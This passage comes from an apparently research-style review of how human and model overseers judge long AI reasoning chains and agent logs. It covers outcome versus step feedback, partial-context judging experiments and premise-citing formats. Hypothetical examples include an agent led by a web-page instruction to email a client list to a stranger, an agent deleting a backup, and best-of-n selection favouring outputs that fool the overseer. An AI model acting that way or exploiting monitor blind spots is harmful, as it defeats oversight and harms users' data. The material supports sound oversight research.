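The advantage also shrinks when a system picks one output from many. In best-of-*n* selection, a scorer rates *n* candidates and the system uses the highest-rated one. Suppose 1% of candidates are wrong but get a higher rating than any sound candidate. One of these wins whenever the set contains any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten candidates, 63% for a hundred and nearly 100% for a thousand. An overseer who samples the losing candidates may learn that such failures exist, but she still has to check the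 winner, and that one output may be the one most likely to fool her.

Finally, a product may need all of its separate outputs to be correct. If a program consists of 1,000 separately written functions and fails whenever one of them fails, it has the same 37% chance of working as the chain, although reviewers can still divide the functions among themselves.

### Replacing serial work with parallel work

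In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that many problems in reasoning, decision-making and physical prediction need more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation is not enough. If they are right, developers often can't avoid the work of checking a long chain by splitting the task into many short pieces.

One of their examples is Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so ten people could fill in ten blanks at once. In a hard puzzle, the blanks depend on one another, so someone has to work through a long line of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people only speed up the easy ones.

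A companion page by Liu and colleagues gives the example of balls bouncing in a box. A formula can give the position of a single ball after ten seconds without calculating each bounce. With five balls, two of them may collide at step 47 only because an earlier collision put them on that path, so the calculation has to follow the collisions in order.

The formal definition uses circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each gate needs the previous one's output. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with width that grows at most polynomially with input size and depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of input size. Any other problem is inherently serial. Designers can often make a circuit shallower, but usually by making it exponentially wider, which soon becomes impractical.

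As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the hypothesis depends on the widely held but unproved belief that some problems with reasonably fast solutions are inherently serial. The definition also concerns the general case, so a parallel method might still solve most cases that come up in practice, or approximate the answer well enough. Sometimes people can ask a different question, such as what the temperature of a room will be instead of where every particle will be, and then they don't have to follow the collisions. For existing models, Liu and colleagues cite measurements by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer chains beat majority voting across four sets of maths problems when both used the same number of tokens.

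This theory is partly encouraging for overseers. A transformer, the design behind most language models, performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, so it has to spread the work of solving an inherently serial problem over many tokens, which an overseer may be able to read. But Liu and colleagues also suggest using designs that repeat layers internally, which could do more of the serial work before producing any text.

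*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference between one long chain and many short ones can be for one kind of problem. A model gets a list of connections between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to decide which destination the start connects to. Under a standard but unproved assumption, the paper proves that one long enough chain can solve every such problem, while a majority vote over chains of fixed length stays close to chance even if the number of chains grows polynomially.

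They also study maps with *d* junctions in a row, where a shorter route of length *l* and a longer route of length 2*l* lead from each junction to the next. For these maps, they assume that a model can explore only by moving from points it has already reached to their neighbours. An exploration with somewhat more than 2*ld* moves almost always succeeds when *d* is large. An exploration with noticeably fewer than 1.5*ld* moves does little better than guessing, and the number of such explorations needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with *d*.

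In experiments on similar maps with added dead ends, a small model trained on full searches, including wrong turns, solved the task perfectly. A model trained only on shortest routes produced no valid routes on the deepest maps (*d* = 5). It couldn't tell which way was shortest, so its success rate across maps matched the chance of guessing correctly at every junction, 1/(3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹). For *d* = 5, that chance is 1 in 768, so a developer would need about 2,300 short attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

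Training can also lengthen chains unintentionally. When Mirtaheri and colleagues retrained a model on its own successful searches, its rate of valid routes on maps with *d* = 3 rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds, and its chains grew longer. They limit their conclusions to the problems they studied, and their discussion suggests that adding chains becomes more worthwhile once each chain is long enough.

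In this task, however, a long search doesn't make the answer hard to check. An overseer can compare each link of the finished route with the list of connections, and she can divide the links among colleagues, so checking doesn't require serial work even if the search does.

### Checking only the result

An overseer who can check the route doesn't need to read the search that found it. Training this way relies on outcome feedback, which at first seems much less informative than feedback on each step. If a chain of 1,000 steps gets a bad score, the overseer can't tell from the score alone which step caused it.

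Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome feedback requires no more data than learning from step-by-step scores, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the chain. Their method looks for a rule that scores each step so that the scores add up to the observed total for each chain. The trainer then uses these inferred scores as if someone had judged every step.

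For *N* scored chains of *H* steps, the error in the estimated value of a new policy, meaning a way of choosing steps, is at most around

√(*H*³*C* log(*M*/*δ*)/*N*).

*M* is the number of scoring rules considered, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. *C*, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation to how often the policy that produced the data did.

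A rule might infer a score 0.3 too high for one step and 0.3 too low for a later one, and still get the chain's total right. But many chains in the data reach the same situation by different routes and then continue in different ways. If the rule's mistakes before that situation varied from route to route, later mistakes couldn't cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong.

The proof assumes that the data cover the situations the new policy will meet, that the true scoring rule is among the candidates, and that the observed total is the sum of the true step scores. It also requires each situation to contain everything relevant to what follows. This causes a problem for written reasoning, where the situation is normally the entire prefix, so two chains that differ early on never share a situation again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note, in discussing a common training method, that covering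 situations then amounts to covering whole chains, which can be exponentially harder. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 steps, it is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole chain, and the guarantee is of little use for either kind of feedback.

A polynomial factor can also be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis that shares its main title with the paper on rising error rates, calculates that outcome feedback needs about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as process feedback for a chain of *n* steps. This is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100, and the formula gives about 145 times for 1,000. The thesis treats its measured ratio for 20 steps as compatible with Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem, which allows such factors.

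Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the near-equivalence to systems that collect their own data while learning, again assuming good coverage. They also construct two-step problems where the near-equivalence fails if one measures difficulty by the structure of the rewards. With feedback on each step, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as the square of *d*, here the number of dimensions in the reward rule. With outcome feedback it grows exponentially in *d*, so outcomes can be very hard to learn from even when the chain is short.

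In an early experiment, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) trained models to pick the best of 500 solutions to a maths problem. Models trained on step labels picked better than those trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. Lightman and colleagues think the main weakness of checking final answers is that bad reasoning can lead to a right one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that gaps like the one between these models probably come from the learning algorithms, not from a basic shortage of information in outcomes.

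Developers can sometimes score steps by finishing a chain many times from a given point and using the outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that scoring a step by how much it improves the expected result over the average choice at that point works. Using the expected result itself as the score can produce a worse policy. This is a problem if developers take a step verifier whose labels are plain estimates of the chance of success and use its scores directly as rewards.

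All of this assumes that someone can score the outcome correctly. Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until 2040. People may be able to establish the conclusion of a new proof only by checking the proof. The only way to test a recommendation to change a company's security systems may be to make the change. Training on what happens next would then reward the model for its effects on the world, which Finnveden hoped to avoid by using process feedback.

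Checking the result is also too late when a step itself does harm. A low score afterwards would not have restored the PocketOS database. Other harms may never affect the result. Suppose two agents write equally good market reports, but one emails the client list to a stranger while working. If the overseer scores only the reports, both agents get the same score. The observed total then doesn't equal the sum of the true step scores, and collecting more reports won't fix that. To stop the email, the overseer has to judge it before the agent sends it.

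## Experiments in which judges saw only part of the reasoning

An overseer who has to judge an email before an agent sends it may have time to read only a few lines of the agent's log. Her verdict then depends on what those lines leave out. Researchers have had people and models judge from partial extracts like this, mostly with film reviews, school mathematics and the logs of software agents.

### Judging film reviews from quotations

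Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide thinking into small self-contained pieces, tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false.

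The same expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. The argument was a tree, with the claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which could only be quotations.

Each judge saw one step and its premises, but not the review, and had to say whether the step followed from the premises. Some saw the top claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

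Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. It tested each claim alone (depth 0), with quotations (depth 1), and with subclaims and quotations (depth 2). Depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps. When judges saw only the claim, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims.

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, for a precision of 0.91. There were 24 true claims in total, so its recall was 0.42. It classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

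These figures are probably too high, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. At least four people judged each step and they often disagreed widely, so Ought had to decide whose estimate to use and how high it had to be to pass. The best setting used almost the lowest estimate for each step and a pass mark of 23%, so a single very doubtful judge could make a claim fail. When Ought used the 25th percentile of the estimates and a pass mark of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59.

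The study has other weaknesses, most of which Ought itself lists. The experts were employees who knew what the experiment was for, and they chose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Depth 2 did only slightly better than depth 1, whose accuracy was 0.65 at its best setting, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. The safest conclusion seems to be that people who see single steps can catch some bad arguments, since judges found a very weak step in nine of the trees with false claims and in one of the trees with true claims.

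### Why the quotations misled people

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. With the 25th percentile and the 50% pass mark, Ought's method accepted nine false claims. Many claims in the study had the same structure. A quotation *q* made a statement *S* likely, but the full text *t* made it very unlikely:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these quotations will reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them was a college graduate.

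The second expert knew this but could quote only 200 characters to show it. In some trees, 300 characters would have been enough. In others, the correcting details were scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters, so no short passage could replace them. The judge had less than the minimum context she needed, and she could not tell this from the quotations.

Ought's most common diagnosis, given for eight of the nine false claims, was that judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. In one tree, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the spread of the film's artistic view of history. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the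 ban. No subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, though together they seem to support the claim.

Gaps like this are harder to spot than false statements, which the judge can see and question. To notice missing evidence, she has to work out what the claim would need and compare that with what she has. The second expert couldn't point out the gap either, because no quotation from a review can show what the review leaves out. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations, but had not tested this.

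The method also rejected 12 true claims. In six of these trees, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review praised a film mainly through a paragraph describing the small humiliations its heroine suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, but hardly any of its sentences are positive on their own, so a judge who sees only one or two has little reason to accept that the reviewer liked the film. The experts' own mistakes in writing claims and trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, so limited context wasn't the only cause.

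### Ten minutes per programmer

An earlier experiment limited how long each person worked rather than how much text they could see. From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a programming relay with input from Ought's team. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles that checks answers automatically.

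The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The organisers thought one player working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem of this kind. But they had run no proper comparison, and they had spread the players across so many problems that only 25 had more than five people in the chain. They therefore concluded only that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient than solo players.

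One participant later recalled that some turns opened with a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could do without understanding the full problem.

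The relay tested doing the work rather than judging it. Judging is easier in one respect, because a judge doesn't have to decide what to do next, but she must do the same reading before she can start. A judge who reads 20 steps a minute for ten minutes can reach step 200 having read every earlier step. Neither she nor any colleague with the same limit can reach step 612 that way.

The longest relay also happened to test judging. Forty-one people worked in turn on one problem and made substantial progress, but when the last of them finished, a bug in one line of code still gave one digit of a number the wrong starting value. The organisers thought the bug was hard to find in ten minutes because the problem was so large and complex. This is a single case, and the players were trying to write code as well as check it, but it shows that an error can go unnoticed by many readers if none of them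 has time to take in all of the work.

### Guessing which earlier step mattered

If an overseer can't read everything, she might try to pick out the earlier steps that a later one depends on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a version of this skill in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 easy school problems. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one.

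Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a chain of reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose deletion changed the target. As a hint, they also saw how the changed target would begin. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Taking longer didn't help. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

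In the study's example, a question asks how many metres James runs a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the marked sentences also gives the sprint length as 60 metres, and most readers would probably choose it. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began planning what to find first. Deleting the sentence about 60 metres made no difference, presumably because the figure was still in the question.

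Levy and colleagues measured what caused the model to write a sentence, which can differ from what supports the sentence. A judge checking whether each sprint is 60 metres needs the sentence that gives the length, or the question. "Let me break this down" doesn't help her check it. The low scores therefore don't show that people are bad at finding a step's premises. The method also misses a dependence whenever the chain or the question contains the same information twice.

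The result matters more for an overseer who wants to know why a model did something. If an agent emails a client list to a stranger, she may read the log and conclude that an instruction on a web page caused it. In this experiment, people's explanations of this kind were mostly wrong, even for arithmetic they could easily follow. Their accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 figure is below chance, which suggests that the sentences people found convincing were often the wrong ones.

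### Models that saw less

Developers mostly use models to judge long chains, because models read faster than people and cost less. At minimum, such a judge sees the user's request and the final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this setup with a simulated customer support desk, where a script defines the correct behaviour and every label is exact. He inserted a fault into one step of each correct run. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged.

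A judge that saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. But each faulty run had the same request and reply as the clean run it came from, and the judge flagged the clean runs just as often, so it had detected none of the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of the four kinds and none of 100 clean runs. Real logs are much messier than those of a scripted support desk, so the perfect score may not carry over to them. In either setting, the share of faults a judge catches means little unless we also know how often it flags sound work.

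A judge can also be shown only a step's premises, a middle option between the final reply and the whole chain. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on the solutions whose steps they had labelled. In the ordinary setup, a model saw the problem, the chain so far and the current step, and had to label the step as correct, wrong in itself, or an inherited error. In the premises setup, a model first listed the step's premises. It then checked the step's mathematics while seeing only that step, and checked the step's logic against the premises alone. A program then followed the links between steps and marked a sound step as an inherited error if one of its premises was wrong.

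The premises setup was better on average for six of the seven models on all four sets of problems. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on school problems rose from 69% to 80%. The table gives the percentage of steps that two of the models classified correctly in school problems where the solution reached a wrong answer.

| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, chain so far | Llama 3.1 70B, premises | GPT-4o, chain so far | GPT-4o, premises |
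|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97 | 89 | 96 | 94 |
| Wrong in itself | 61 | 75 | 48 | 55 |
| Inherited error | 12 | 58 | 13 | 45 |

The largest gain is on inherited errors, but some of it has little to do with how much the judge read. In the premises setup, the program found these errors by following links, so the model never had to recognise one. In the ordinary setup, a judge got no credit if it noticed a problem with such a step but labelled the step wrong in itself. The gain of 7 to 14 points on steps that are wrong in themselves is better evidence that reading less helps, although the premises setup also split one question into two, which may explain some of that gain.

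Mukherjee and colleagues think that models lean towards marking steps as correct and that irrelevant text makes this worse. Judges that saw only the premises objected more often to sound steps, which fits this explanation. On correct solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 91% to 51%. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that did worse overall with premises on those problems.

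False alarms add up in long chains, where most steps are sound. In a chain of 1,000 steps with ten faults, GPT-4o's rates would produce about 14 false alarms if it saw the chain so far and about 80 if it saw only the premises. An overseer would have to check them all to find at most ten real faults. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may cope better with irrelevant text.

### Adding the later steps

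Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, instead gave the judge more than the prefix. Their step verifier receives the problem, the earlier steps, its own verdicts on those steps, the current step and everything after it. It checks whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it is sound on its own, and whether it still serves the original problem.

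The verifier was shown the later steps because models that reason at length try things out. Step 12 may show that an odd-looking move at step 8 was the key to the solution, but a judge that stops reading at step 8 is likely to report that move as the first error. The verifier misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the two additions separately and together. The scores below are out of 100. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step, and PRMBench tests whether it can detect a range of finer faults.

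| What the verifier saw besides the problem, the earlier steps and the current step | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0 | 66.2 |
| Its verdicts on the earlier steps | 56.3 | 71.6 |
| The later steps | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| Both | 72.3 | 72.9 |

On ProcessBench, adding only the verdicts makes no real difference and adding only the later steps gains about four points, but adding both gains 15. On PRMBench, the later steps add little once the judge has the verdicts. The value of seeing more therefore depends on both the task and what else the judge has. The figures may also exaggerate the effect, because a verifier trained with all of this text might do badly without it for lack of training on partial text.

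Extra context didn't make up for a weaker judge. The largest version of the verifier scored 75.8 on ProcessBench. In the same comparison, o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 87.9 without this special training.

When the whole solution already exists, the later steps are easy to include, and they added only about 10% to the text the verifier had to process. When a system uses the verifier to choose each next step, the later steps don't exist yet, so a model has to finish every candidate solution first, which added 72%.

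The difficulty is more basic with actions, because an overseer deciding whether to let an agent delete a backup can't first see what the agent does after the deletion. She could ask the agent for its plan, but the agent might not follow it.

### Guesses that a judge takes as final

A step can also mislead a judge who doesn't know how firmly the model meant it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, may have come across an example while training models to make fewer false statements. An evaluator model split each text into claims and checked each one against reference documents or search results. The text received the accuracy reward only if every claim passed.

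The experiment had three versions. In the first, the evaluator checked every claim in the model's chain of thought. In the second, it checked only the final answer. In the third, it checked a summary that the model wrote after it finished reasoning.

Checking every claim in the chain was resource-intensive. It improved the trained model's accuracy when the model had to answer from a supplied document, but reduced its accuracy on open questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may have treated tentative or self-corrected steps as final claims, and so penalized the model for errors it had already fixed.

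They didn't test this explanation, but the method makes it plausible. Suppose a model writes "The treaty was perhaps signed in 1871. No, that was the armistice, so 1872." An evaluator that pulls out single claims may extract "The treaty was signed in 1871", which is false and omits both the "perhaps" and the correction. Because one failed claim removes the whole reward for accuracy, a model that writes down its doubts will do worse in training than one that doesn't. An overseer who wants to read those doubts has reason to avoid that kind of training.

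Wang and colleagues chose the summaries as a compromise, but their results only weakly support that choice. On the test with supplied documents, models trained on final answers alone got 82% of answers entirely right, compared with 79% for models trained on summaries. On 100 open questions, one model did better with summaries (52% against 43%) and the other did slightly worse (73% against 75%). A summary also shows only what the model included.

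### Judges with long transcripts

School problems take a few steps, while an agent's log can run to hundreds. *DeFA* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements of accuracy by length, testing methods for finding the step responsible for a failure in recorded agent runs. Its own method, the best of those tested, identified the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

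Naming the exact faulty step gets harder for any judge as runs get longer, so lower accuracy on long runs does not by itself show worse understanding. A random guess is right 5% of the time in a run of 20 steps and 1.25% of the time in a run of 80. If those lengths are typical, the method was about nine times as accurate as chance on the shorter runs and about 14 times as accurate on the longer ones. An overseer who uses it to find the fault in a long log still gets a wrong answer about five times in six.

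Accuracy on single steps is a fairer measure of whether judges lose track than accuracy at finding the first error, because a longer run doesn't add to the possible answers for each step. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that judges' accuracy at labelling single steps was 4 to 13 points lower on long runs, depending on the model, while their accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower.

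Longer runs also contain more errors that a judge could mistake for the critical one. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run, although each run had only one critical error. They found more errors in longer runs. To identify the critical error, a judge has to know what happened after each error and whether the agent recovered from it. The seven models in the study were also less accurate at this on longer runs.

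Accuracy did not decline steadily with length in every test. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relation between run length and the accuracy of a small judge model (7 billion parameters) on one set of failed runs. On a second set, finding the exact step that mattered became particularly hard in very long runs, where irrelevant text surrounded it.

Judges of ordinary answers show a similar pattern. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, had models choose the better of two answers to a question about a document, or the better of two summaries of it. Accuracy generally fell as the documents grew to about 11,000 tokens, although one judge's accuracy held steady. The longer documents were more often used for summaries than for questions, so the task changed along with the length.

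None of these studies fully separates the effect of length from that of difficulty. Long runs usually come from harder tasks, which would be harder to judge even in a short transcript. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to have judges assess the same step with increasing amounts of the surrounding text. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to this, but only with short solutions.

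### When leaving text out is safe

Mukherjee and colleagues' judges did better when they saw less text, while Ought's judges made mistakes because they saw too little of it. In both experiments the judge saw a step together with its premises, so the amount of context alone can't explain the difference.

Part of the explanation is probably that premises support a conclusion differently in mathematics than in arguments from evidence. In mathematics, a conclusion that follows from its premises still follows whatever else the chain contains. The tank's 600 litres at 25 litres a minute make 24 minutes regardless of the other steps. A judge who is checking only whether the step follows therefore loses nothing when the rest of the text is removed, and has less to distract her. When the premises are evidence, a new fact can cancel their support. The quotations about rich kids support the claim about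 high-school activists until the judge learns that one of them has finished college.

Many steps in an agent's log are like the film reviews in this respect. In the database example, a list of the deletion's premises would include the successful test of the new backup but omit any later action that damaged that backup, because the deletion doesn't rely on such an action. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes a related distinction for agents that handle transactions, sorting the defects that judges miss into those confined to one turn of a conversation and those that depend on the state across several turns.

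A judge also needs to see the surrounding steps when a chain corrects itself, even in mathematics. A later step can withdraw an earlier one or show that an odd move was sensible, which is why Zhang and colleagues' verifier did better when it also saw later steps. The guess about the treaty is another example, because the correction comes after the claim.

An overseer could therefore split the work between two judges. The first would see a step with its premises and decide whether the step follows from them. The second would check the rest of the log only for anything that cancels those premises, such as a moved file or a withdrawn figure. The second judge would still have to read everything, but would have a much narrower question to answer than a judge who must assess every step. None of these experiments tried this arrangement.

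The two experiments also differed in who chose the extract. In Mukherjee and colleagues' test, a model with no stake in the verdict listed the premises. In Ought's, the extract came from an expert whose job was to make the claim look true, which meant finding misleading quotations when the claim was false. An overseer who asks a model to select the lines that justify its own action is in the same position as Ought's judges, and she may not have a second expert who has read the whole log.

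## Writing reasoning so that a step needs less context

How much an overseer has to read depends partly on how the model wrote its reasoning. If step 612 of the thousand-step argument is "Since the second case is impossible, n must be even", she has to go back through the previous 611 steps to judge it. The model could have written "n is a whole number, and step 388 showed that n is not odd, so n is even." The inference is the same, but she can now see at once that it is sound, and she only needs to look up step 388 if she wants to confirm what it says. She still doesn't know whether step 388 is correct.

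Developers can get reasoning in this form by splitting a task into subtasks that make sense alone, having the model state the premises of each step, making it work in short stretches with a limited record passed between them, or having it write a proof that a program can check.

### Splitting a task into self-contained pieces

Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can split a large piece of thinking into many small tasks, with each worker seeing only what one task requires. Ought's film-review experiment tested whether people could judge arguments in this form. Ought also built software this way for Elicit, its AI research assistant. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes the method.

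Their programs call a language model once for each subtask. A developer starts with a very simple split of the task, runs the program on examples with known answers and scores the results. She then reads the input and output of individual calls to find the one that went wrong. She improves that call, often by splitting it further, and runs the program again.

Reppert and colleagues use "supervision" to mean checking the outputs or behaviour of individual steps. The supervisor is the developer, who always has the correct answer and looks for a faulty step only when she already knows there is one. Her job is therefore much easier than that of an overseer who doesn't know whether the result is right.

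One task was to read a report of a medical trial, decide whether the trial used a placebo, and describe the placebo if so. Elicit's existing program ranked the paragraphs by relevance and gave the top one to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. The program classified 71% of 48 test trials correctly and described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20 trials. The developers found that all 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo, and that the ranking had missed the paragraph that said so most clearly in each one. In ten of them, it had found no evidence of a placebo. Ought's human judges had the same trouble, answering sensibly from extracts that lacked the key evidence.

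The developers then had the program query the model about each paragraph separately and combine the answers, which raised classification accuracy to 98%. For the description, they gave the model several relevant paragraphs instead of one, and accuracy rose to 65%. They had also added a series of questions about each patient group, based on how they read such papers themselves. The recorded calls showed that these questions had contributed almost nothing. Whenever the answers pointed to a likely placebo group, they also suggested that patients might have known which group they were in, so the program answered "unclear".

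The example shows the benefit of readable intermediate results, but part of the task was easy. A program that only searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly, though it described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

Making text self-contained can also lower accuracy. In a second task, about how many participants followed a trial's instructions, the developers tried a "decontextualize" step, a term that usually means rewriting a passage to make sense by itself. Accuracy at identifying the experiments in a paper rose from 55% to 65%, but accuracy on the main question fell from 61% to 54%, and the figures don't show why.

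The main objection to factored cognition is that some tasks don't split into subtasks. Reppert and colleagues cite Press and others, who measured a "compositionality gap". Even when a model answered every sub-question correctly, it got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time, though the gap narrowed when the model reasoned in writing first. Inherently serial problems, such as the colliding balls, are even harder to split. A subtask can include the results of earlier collisions, but the subtasks then form a chain, and an error in one passes to the next.

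A developer must also know how to split the task, which is easier for a familiar job like reading trial reports than for a new problem. Reppert and colleagues say their splits helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. Newer models read long texts better, so that benefit is probably smaller now. Reppert and colleagues also expected this approach to fall behind training on outcomes in performance unless developers had much better tools for it.

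### Steps that name their premises

If a task has to remain a chain, the model can still identify what each step uses. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a format for this called Natural Program, in which the model lists the minimal set of premises for each step as it writes. A verifier then receives the full text of those premises, the step, and an instruction to double-check the reasoning and answer yes or no. Because the premises are already listed, no second model has to read the chain to work them out, as one did in Mukherjee and colleagues' study.

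In the tank problem, step 1 would cite two facts from the question, that the drain removes 20 litres a minute and that the hose adds 5. A verifier who sees these facts next to "The rates add up to 25 litres a minute" has all she needs to spot the mistake. Step 3 would cite steps 1 and 2, and the verifier would pass it. A program could then follow the citation back to step 1 and mark step 3 as an inherited error.

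This could make a long chain much less work to check. Suppose each of 1,000 steps cites two premises. Someone checking a step reads three statements instead of about 500 on average, and 1,000 people could check one step each at the same time, reading 3,000 statements between them. If every step follows from its premises, no step relies on a later one and the given facts are true, the whole chain is correct, because every premise is either a given fact or a step that somebody has checked. The guarantee holds only if every step is checked, because a random sample can easily miss a single faulty one.

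Later work makes the format stricter. *VeryTrace* (2026) gives every step a type, which determines how to check it. An "assume" step takes a premise from the context, a "deduce" step draws a logical inference, and a "conclude" step states the final answer. For a "compute" step, a program evaluates the expression and compares the result with the value the model recorded. This catches arithmetic errors, but a compute step that adds 20 and 5 would still pass. To catch the real mistake, a judge needs to see a separate deduce step such as "the net rate is the sum of the two rates".

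*VeriCoT* (2025) looks for a step's premises after the model has written the step. It translates the step into a logical formula and tests whether the statements established so far imply or contradict it. If they do neither, a model proposes supporting premises from the source documents or from common sense. The method drops any premise that conflicts with the established statements and combines the rest. This can reveal unstated assumptions in the step.

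Premises found in this way may not be the ones that led the model to the step, and a model that lists premises as it writes can also get them wrong. Whether this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. If the overseer wants to know whether a mathematical claim is correct, a valid argument from true premises proves that it is, however the model arrived at it.

If a supervisor wants to know why an agent did something, a citation to the wrong premise can mislead her badly. Suppose an agent emails out a client list and cites the user's request to "keep our partners informed", but the actual cause was an instruction on a web page. The citation looks reasonable, and Levy and colleagues' participants were poor at spotting such causes.

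As the database example showed, a list of premises also leaves out whatever counts against the step. The agent could try to fill that gap by adding the premise "nothing has changed the new backup since the test". A consistency check would keep this premise as long as no established statement contradicted it, even if the backup was damaged. Writing the assumption down still helps the overseer, because she can then have someone inspect the backup.

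### Short stretches joined by a carried state

A developer can go further and restrict what the model itself sees. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, did this to save computation, not to help overseers. A model that reasons at length normally refers back to everything it has written each time it produces a token, so the total cost grows roughly with the square of the length. The researchers instead made it continue from a carried state of limited size. ("Markovian" describes a process whose future depends only on its present state.)

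Their procedure, Delethink, has four steps:

1. Give the model the question and let it write up to *C* tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, remove everything from its view except the question and the last *m* tokens.
3. Let it write up to *C* − *m* more tokens.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until it finishes or has written *I* stretches.

The model can write at most *C* + (*I* − 1)(*C* − *m*) tokens. In the main experiment, *C* was about 8,000, *m* was half of that and *I* was 5, so the limit was 24,000 tokens. The procedure also keeps the first hundred or so tokens of the first stretch alongside the question, because they may contain a plan.

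With these settings, each full stretch after the first adds 4,000 tokens, and the next stretch starts with exactly those 4,000. A finding from two stretches back is still available only if the model repeated it in between. The model isn't told what to repeat, so it has to learn what it will need later from the training reward, which is 1 for a right answer within the limit and 0 otherwise.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) in this way and compared it with one trained to reason for up to 24,000 tokens with its full history. The Delethink model scored higher on three sets of competition mathematics problems and matched or slightly beat the ordinary model on science and programming questions. When both models were allowed to reason beyond 24,000 tokens, the ordinary model soon stopped improving, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000. The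 researchers estimated that training with an average of roughly 95,000 tokens per answer would take a single H100 chip 7 months with Delethink and 27 months with the ordinary method.

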